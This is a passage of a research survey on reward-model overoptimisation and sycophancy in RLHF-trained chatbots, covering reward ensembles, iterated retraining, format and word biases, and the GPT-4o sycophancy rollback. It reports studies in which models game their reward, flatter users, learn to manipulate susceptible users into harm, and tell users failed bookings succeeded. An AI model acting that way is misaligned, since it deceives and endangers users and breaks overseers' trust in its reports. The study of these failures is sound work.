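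When larger language models judged the results, groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the groups were built from separately trained language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also supports the approach, using Gao and colleagues' design with a stand-in for human judges. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that assistants still overused formulaic answer formats, because the reward models in a group had all learned from the same human choices and all favoured those formats.

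*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss caused by independent errors in n reward models shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. A bias that the models share doesn't shrink as more are added, and the policy ends up optimised for it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides an example from mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. Several language models judged the policy's solutions, and their combined judgments determined the reward. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to produce solutions that satisfied all the judges.

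### Retraining the reward model

Another remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest replies and retrain the reward model, as Anthropic did every week for its early assistant. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds of training cover the same total distance d, and each new reward model is as reliable near the current policy as the first was at the start, the true reward rises by

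β × d × log k

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward from a single round of reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.7. Two rounds that together cover the same distance would reach 2.30, and four would reach 3.24. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small, 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. But most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still over-optimised somewhat.

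How each round was set up made a large difference. The best approach trained each reward model on the preferences from every round so far and restarted the policy from its supervised fine-tuned version each time, both of which Bai and colleagues had done at Anthropic. Continuing from the previous round's policy was risky because a badly over-optimised policy often failed to recover. Its outputs had become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer good alternatives to reward. Restarting avoids this but discards whatever the policy had learned.

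Retraining the reward model may even entrench errors, because the policy's output becomes the next reward model's training data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this loop mathematically. In its simulations, the policy approached the ideal and then drifted away, particularly when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted.

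They propose adjusting each reply's score for the effect that reply would have on the next reward model. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to the latest reward model's score for the reply minus the previous model's score. If retraining lowered the score from 3.0 to 2.4, the previous model was probably overrating such replies, and the policy's reward falls further, in proportion to the 0.6 drop.

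In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answering factual questions, a second language model supplied the preferences and a third judged the answers. A version of this method that developers could use in practice did slightly better than ordinary retraining, winning 242 comparisons, losing 201 and tying 374. Another version won more clearly, by 440 to 256, but it consulted the model that supplied the preferences about each candidate reply. With real people, that would mean asking for human judgments throughout training.

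Baldo and colleagues tried a more targeted form of retraining. They listed the bad habits their counselling policy had developed and built about 15,000 new pairs, each pairing a high-scoring reply that had none of these habits with a reply that had at least one. They added the pairs to the original training set of about 30,000 and trained a new reward model. When they trained a policy with it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of this policy's bad habits were new. The two reward models had nearly the same accuracy on test data, 78.5% and 78.6%.

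### Penalties that change during training

In Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues' own remedy, GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's recent replies every five steps, along with their scores. It looks for faults in the replies that training is about to reinforce, and describes any new one as a penalty that a judge can check on a single reply. It must find the fault in replies to at least two different prompts, and it can add only one penalty at a time. A smaller language model then checks every reply against the current list, and the reward becomes

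reward = r(y) − λ × (number of penalties that apply to y)

with λ set to 0.5. Suppose one reply gets 1.4 from the reward model but has three of the listed faults, while a plainer reply gets 0.9 and has none. The first reply's reward falls to −0.1, so training now favours the plainer one. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies trigger it any more.

In counselling, the method produced 20 penalties over the 200 steps, including penalties for asking several questions at once, explaining the science behind a breathing exercise unasked, and inserting asides between dashes. The 15 penalties for stories included ones for raising the stakes to a cosmic scale, adding sentimental epilogues, and having a villain give up after one short speech.

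In one counselling example, a client worried about a grandfather's health wrote that all they could do was pray. The policy trained on the reward model alone began with "Okay, I hear you", summarised the client's troubles, and asked whether they wanted to talk about something else or carry on. The policy trained with penalties asked what the client was praying for.

With the penalties, the final score was 3.80 instead of 3.37 on the counselling benchmark, and 60.5 instead of 54.8 on the writing benchmark. The reward model's scores were lower than without the penalties, as expected if some of the earlier increase had come from exploiting its errors. The method also helped when training used whole conversations with a simulated patient.

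The penalties slowed over-optimisation but didn't end it. Scores on both benchmarks finished somewhat below their peaks of 3.92 and 62.1. A fairer comparison is with a policy trained on the reward model alone and stopped at its best point, which would have scored 3.69 and 58.9. The policies trained with penalties beat it by 0.23 and 3.2 points at their peaks, but by only 0.11 and 1.6 at the end of training. The results seem to come from one training run of each kind, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

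A more serious difficulty is that GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged both benchmarks, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid what GLM 5.2 in particular rates poorly. The researchers had two other models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judge the same counselling conversations, and the advantage late in training was similar or larger with both. The researchers didn't report such a check for the stories, and no people judged either task.

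The instructions GLM 5.2 received for writing penalties may also have produced some of the gain, because they listed excessive length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical faults. About half of the late-training improvement in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rewards natural replies without repeated phrases or templates. The other four, including clinical competence and ethical conduct, each improved much less.

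The method works from the policy's output, so it can act only after a habit has appeared. "Okay" spread just as quickly with Dynalize as without it until a penalty explicitly covered the word. The most common counselling faults never quite disappeared, so their penalties stayed and the list tended to grow. The judge also has to read every reply, which adds to the cost of training.

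## Where do the models' verbal habits come from?

Chatbots favour certain words, sentence patterns and layouts, even where these don't improve the response. The "Okay" openings and "galactic" plots of Baldo and colleagues' models are extreme cases. Such habits can grow from a tiny advantage in the reward, because training applies the same advantage to every prompt.

A slight preference among readers can make a model use a word far more often. Suppose readers prefer a reply that contains a particular word 52.4% of the time, other things being equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, the word then adds log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1, to the reward. If the reference model uses the word in 1% of replies, the best policy under the standard objective uses it in 2.6% of replies when β is 0.1, and in 55% when β is 0.02.

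A bulleted list looks the same in a recipe as in a eulogy. If the reward model has learned that lists are good without learning when, every update pushes the policy towards lists. Improvements in substance don't add up in the same way, because what makes a recipe better has little to do with what makes a eulogy better, so updates on the two teach the policy different things. Changing a reply's format is also usually easier than improving its content, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Lists to Emojis*.

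### Length

Early RLHF made replies longer, which many researchers dismissed as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement came from longer replies. They used three sets of preferences: people's judgements of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack Exchange), and conversations in which a language model had been prompted to write better and worse replies (RLCD). They trained a reward model on each set and used it to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters.

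| Preferences | Longer reply preferred in the data | Average length before and after training, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers grouped replies into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, replies of the same length scored hardly any better after training.

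Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded replies only for coming close to a longer target length. Language models standing in for human annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned rewards. These judges may have favoured length, but length alone doesn't explain their preferences. The longest of eight replies from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these replies were longer than those of the length-trained policies. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its replies with extra description.

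Longer replies were preferred only slightly more often in the WebGPT data, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among replies to the same prompt. The model learned little from most pairs of replies. On the few where it became confident, rightly or wrongly, it mostly gave the longer reply the higher score.

Developers have since built preference data to avoid this bias, but have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a correct answer can be made wordier without becoming wrong. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was long.

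### Lists, bold type and emoji

Zhang and colleagues built pairs of replies that differed in only one formatting feature. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with emoji 87% of the time. Reward models varied; FsfairX, for example, chose bold type 95.5% of the time but emoji only 15%. People voting on Arena also tended to choose replies with bold type and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did, and showed no such preference for emoji. Some of these habits may therefore come from using language models as judges.

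A reward model can learn a preference from very little biased data. The researchers removed every reply with a list from a preference dataset, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred reply differed from the rejected one only by having a list. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same amount of biased data raised its preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%.

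Policies trained on such rewards used more lists and bold type, especially when they learned from replies they generated during training. A policy trained with online DPO was about as biased towards these formats after 20,000 prompts as one trained with ordinary DPO was after 60,000, and its bias then kept growing. The policy keeps producing the favoured format in its new replies, and the reward model keeps rewarding it.

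*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people more directly. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two replies had a list, that reply was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. When the researchers rewrote answers to add structure, the reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. People who judged the same rewritten pairs liked structure about as much as the models did, so the gap between the two percentages does not show that the models greatly exaggerate human taste.

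Technical jargon is a clearer case of exaggeration. Responses with jargon won only 54.4% of comparisons in the training data, but on rewritten pairs the reward models disagreed with most readers more than half the time. Across the study's five features, which also included length, vagueness and flattery, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

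### Correcting one bias can feed another

The simplest correction is to delete every preference pair that contains the unwanted format. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, they lost 57% of the data and the reward model got worse. They did better with a reward model that produces two scores, one trained to follow the amount of formatting and the other trained to be independent of it. Using only the second score cut the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

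Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which they had rewritten the losing reply to contain the fault. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vague replies and 17 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure because the models now undervalued lists that people liked.

Another approach corrects a reward model after training. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between the model's internal representations of wordy and concise answers, then removed that component before the model scored a reply. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 replies, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on mathematics rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for length during scoring, along with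 paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

Correcting a reward score doesn't guarantee a better policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO and an existing reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, replies shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither change occurred without the penalty.

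Confidence probably rose because reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and hedges add words, so a length penalty further trains the policy to drop them. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that overconfidence caused the wrong answers.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none had enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy or select its replies, then measuring features that nobody meant to change.

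### Overused words

Words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became far more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether preference training was responsible. They gave two versions of a small Llama model, Base and Instruct, the first halves of about 9,850 medical abstracts from 2020 to complete. Unlike Base, Instruct had been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

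Instruct used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. Of the 814 words that it used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts. But the comparison can't separate the effects of DPO from those of supervised fine-tuning or Instruct's other training.

To test the role of human preferences, the researchers paired abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire labellers in poorer countries. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, the figure used in the example at the start of this section.

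Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, although one person could make up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between texts, and its margin of error implies a range from about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

The most overused word, "nuanced", also fits the explanation badly. When the version with more overused words contained it, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The researchers suggest that the word stood out to participants and put them off, as "delve" now does. If so, the experiment reveals little about what labellers liked before these words became notorious.

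### At which stage do habits appear?

Some open models come with a copy from each stage of training, which makes it easier to tell which stage introduced a habit. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The base model of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that answer in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, the word made up 14% of answers, but DPO reduced this to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%. Imitation introduced this habit, and preference training weakened it. The result concerns one word in one model, and two smaller model families never gave that answer at any stage.

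The pattern "it's not X, it's Y" has a different history. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls RLHF probably the decisive cause of its overuse, but presents this as an inference from research on single words. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on the Mandarin equivalent. Five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as people did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 307 of the models' uses, and the researchers audited the labels. About 53% of these uses were correct but unneeded, often because they rejected an idea that nobody had raised. Among 33 human uses, the share was 33%.

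Reward models and LLM judges seem to encourage the "not X, but Y" pattern. Three of five reward models usually scored it higher than the same sentence rearranged as "Y, not X", even where the pattern was unneeded. Two LLM judges favored the pattern just as much when nothing in the context called for it. One described such a sentence, about the footballer Lionel Messi's World Cup title, as "slightly odd logically" but still chose it.

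The pattern became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five open model families that Peng and colleagues examined, and rose again after DPO in the two families with a post-DPO version. In those two families' preference data, chosen replies contained the pattern 15% and 27% more often than rejected ones. This is consistent with preference training reinforcing the habit, but the researchers didn't test it by retraining a model without those pairs. Even after training, most of the open models used the pattern less than people do, so their training didn't reproduce whatever made it so common in the commercial models.

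### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of how a reward created a habit. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increase didn't seem alarming.

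The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, with an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with it as without it.

The instruction explained some of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies produced during reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with replies to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher, or whether people, a reward model or an LLM judge supplied that reward. The case shows how a reward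 for style can create a verbal habit, but it isn't evidence that human labellers preferred these words.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without it. The same parameters produce both kinds of reply, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one instruction can make it more likely after others. For example, if the share of Nerdy replies that mention goblins tripled from 3% to 9%, the share of other replies that do so might also triple, from 0.03% to 0.09%.

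The habit then spread through reused training data. OpenAI used some of the replies its models wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of these replies mentioned goblins, so training on them made the model more likely to mention goblins too, even without the original reward. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

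OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added a stopgap instruction to Codex, which suppresses the habit in that product without changing the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

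A simple search can find "goblin" in training data, and almost any use of it outside fantasy or folklore is suspect. Removing every "not X, but Y" would also delete sentences that need the contrast, so a filter would have to consider the context of each use. The LLM judges that Peng and colleagues tested showed no sign of considering context in this way.

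## Why do trained chatbots flatter their users?

A sycophantic chatbot may adopt the user's opinion, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, praise work that doesn't deserve it, or assure users that they behaved well when they didn't. Agreement is a fault only when it is unwarranted, so researchers who measure sycophancy need some idea of what an honest reply would be. That is easier to determine for a factual question about rice production than for a quarrel between friends.

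In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used multiple-choice questions to show that language models tend to side with users who have stated their views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in more realistic tasks and investigated whether human preferences contribute to it. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants often gave a poem, argument or maths solution more positive feedback, as judged by GPT-4, when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When users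 attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the mistake in their analysis, although they could name the right poet when asked.

### From raters' choices to the policy

The five assistants had much in common besides human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in Anthropic's training pipeline. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the company's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these differences which reply the crowdworkers had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

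The researchers next tested the reward model for Claude 2, which had been trained on people's choices about helpfulness and a language model's choices about harmlessness. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with three replies: one that agreed convincingly, one that simply corrected the user, and one that explained the correction. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the simple correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

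This was a severe test, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained corrections to the agreeing replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more choices from such workers would not fully solve the problem, since they sometimes can't tell which reply is true.

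Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-n sampling from an earlier model, with n up to 32, the chosen replies repeated fewer mistakes and adopted fewer wrong answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, but they point out that a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have trained it out.

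### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how the same kind of training can increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others. Training with the standard objective makes agreement with a false belief more common if exp(r/β), the factor that multiplies each reply's probability, is larger on average for agreeing replies than for corrections.

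Suppose the reference model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its replies, and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 more than every correction. Training with β = 0.5 raises agreement to 40%, and training with β = 0.1 raises it to 97%. If corrections score 0.5 more instead, agreement falls to 8% at β = 0.5. If the reference model endorsed the mistake only 1% of the time and agreement scored higher, training with β = 0.5 would raise that to less than 3%, so at this β, training adds little sycophancy to a model that reliably gives the right answer.

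The average reward can also be misleading. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so servile that it loses 99% of the time. Agreeing replies then have a slightly lower average reward than corrections, so very light training makes agreement rarer. But stronger training discards the servile replies and favours the other nine, so agreement becomes more common.

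Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This difference may also explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

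They suggest, but haven't tested, that the problem may be worse when people judge replies to their own prompts, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. The same effect would apply to every thumbs-up in a live product, where users rate the answers to their own questions.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), measured the preference for agreement in three sets of human choices. Gemini 3 Flash graded how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

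| Source of the choices | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Voters on Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the comparisons where the replies differed. Much of this preference was reasonable, because it was often strong when the user was right. When the user was wrong, the preference varied between data sets. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

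Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't generally prefer flattery. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could learn to favor agreement without learning when it's appropriate, much as reward models do with bulleted lists. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy each set would produce.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

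The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

Adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.6 higher than a flattering one, while the reward from users' ratings scores the flattering reply 0.8 higher. If the ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.18 higher overall. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights.

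OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

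OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In an A/B test, people used version 12 of Meta's AI characters less, which revealed that the model was bad. OpenAI's test could not provide the same warning because it relied partly on the kind of approval that training had rewarded. A thumbs-up, like a Love reaction, records how a reply felt at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

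OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It hasn't published a test in which it removed only the ratings reward, so its account can't show how much that reward contributed compared with the other changes.

### Singling out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from user ratings if nothing else restrained it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a method related to DPO that uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual responses instead of preference pairs. Language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings, and GPT-4o mini judged most of the results.

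In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and users rated the chatbot poorly when it admitted the failure. Llama had been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the settings, but after a few rounds of training on these ratings, it encouraged drug use and violence. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

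The researchers then varied the share of the therapy chatbot's users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A policy's probabilities depend on the prompt, so it can change its replies to one kind of user without losing reward from the rest. This also makes the behaviour hard to find, since someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

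The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data during training improved their scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though in some cases the model learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

Susceptible users were easy to recognise in the simulation because the prompt included background details implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general, and argue only that some people plausibly behave this way. Their experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify and exploit such people if the conversation reveals that they are susceptible. It doesn't show how many exist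 or how well a chatbot could identify them from ordinary messages.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning made versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training increasingly likely to side with their grader over users or developers. After training on documents about a grader that rewarded finishing the task, a late version broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time. That fell to 9% when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

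### Does sycophancy begin with human feedback?

Studies of open models at different stages of training suggest that some sycophancy starts before training on human feedback, though many researchers blame that feedback for it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence suggesting an answer. They measured whether the suggestion changed each model's answer and how far it shifted the model's probabilities.

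A user's suggestion can influence two models equally but change only one model's answer. Suppose that, before the user suggests a wrong answer, one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 20%, so the right answer leads by log(3), or 1.1. Another model gives them 90% and 2%, a lead of log(45), or 3.8. If the suggestion takes 2 off each lead, the first model changes its answer and the second doesn't. Later training tends to make models more confident in their answers, so counting changed answers can understate how much a model still defers to the user.

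The suggestion influenced every base model, and more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Models presumably learn this from ordinary text, where experts are more often right. By contrast, base models mostly kept their answers when the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every model with later training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. If the objection named another answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as uncertain ones.

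Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 model versions from 30 lines of development and found that most already gave in to users before supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict written in the assistant's name, then had the user disagree. In OLMo-3 7B, the user's opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and by 59 points soon after the developers added text containing instructions. The later training stages raised the figure in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points.

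The two studies differ partly because they tested different things. Yao and colleagues challenged a model's own answers to factual questions, while Huang and Cai challenged moral verdicts that the model hadn't produced, which may be easier to change. The OLMo result also shows that a base model may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, so finding sycophancy in a base model doesn't prove that the sycophancy comes from books and web pages.

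Later training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gave way on. In one of Huang and Cai's stories, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When a user disagreed with the planted verdict on this story, the chance that Hermes-3, one of the models, would reverse it rose from 12% to 94%. Models trained from the same base in different ways gave way on different stories, even when their average rates were similar. A developer therefore can't assume that two models with the same base and the same score have the same weaknesses.

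Feedback from language models can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an LLM judge as the reward. Claude Opus wrote the judge's rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

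After 1,000 steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite. At step 10, the gap was 0.3 percentage points. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy; among randomly chosen values, some increased it and others reduced it. A language model also graded the results. The experiment shows that a well-meaning rubric can produce sycophancy without human raters, but not that this is common.

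Human feedback is one of several causes of flattery. During pretraining, models already learn to take account of what users believe, and preference training can strengthen or weaken that tendency depending on what it rewards. There is stronger evidence that preference training makes models give in when a user objects without giving a reason, though this evidence comes mainly from small open models.

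### How common is it in 2026?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined how chatbots respond to users' accounts of their own conduct. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions about 49% more often than people did. If people approved of the user's behaviour in 40 out of 100 cases, the models would approve in about 60.

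According to Sina's *《科学》重磅：当AI变得谄媚，我们失去了什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study also found that a sycophantic chatbot left people who asked for relationship advice more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that rewarded approval or return visits would favour this chatbot over one that gave better advice.

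*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested whether 50 published findings about language models still held for 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Models' tendency to match their praise to the user's preferences was one of only three effects that had grown stronger. But models now rarely abandoned correct answers when challenged, and six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared. The study therefore does not show that sycophancy rose overall, and average trends can hide large differences between models.

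Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages intended to draw out unwarranted agreement and tested 14 commercial and open models on them. The share of replies that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. On average, the models did so for 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from those who welcomed it.

All 14 models became more sycophantic when given a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. The average rate of sycophancy rose by 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The test used invented people and deliberately difficult messages, so the rates don't show how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. But the results suggest that a memory feature can make a chatbot more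 sycophantic without further training.

Companies now publish their own figures on sycophancy. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than its predecessor on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. The drop shows progress on the company's tests, but because it is relative, it doesn't show how often the newer model still flatters people.

### What reduces it?

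OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o failure mainly by changing how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy, said that behavioural problems could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and planned early trials with volunteers. These steps can stop a sycophantic model from reaching the public, but developers still need a way to train a less sycophantic one.

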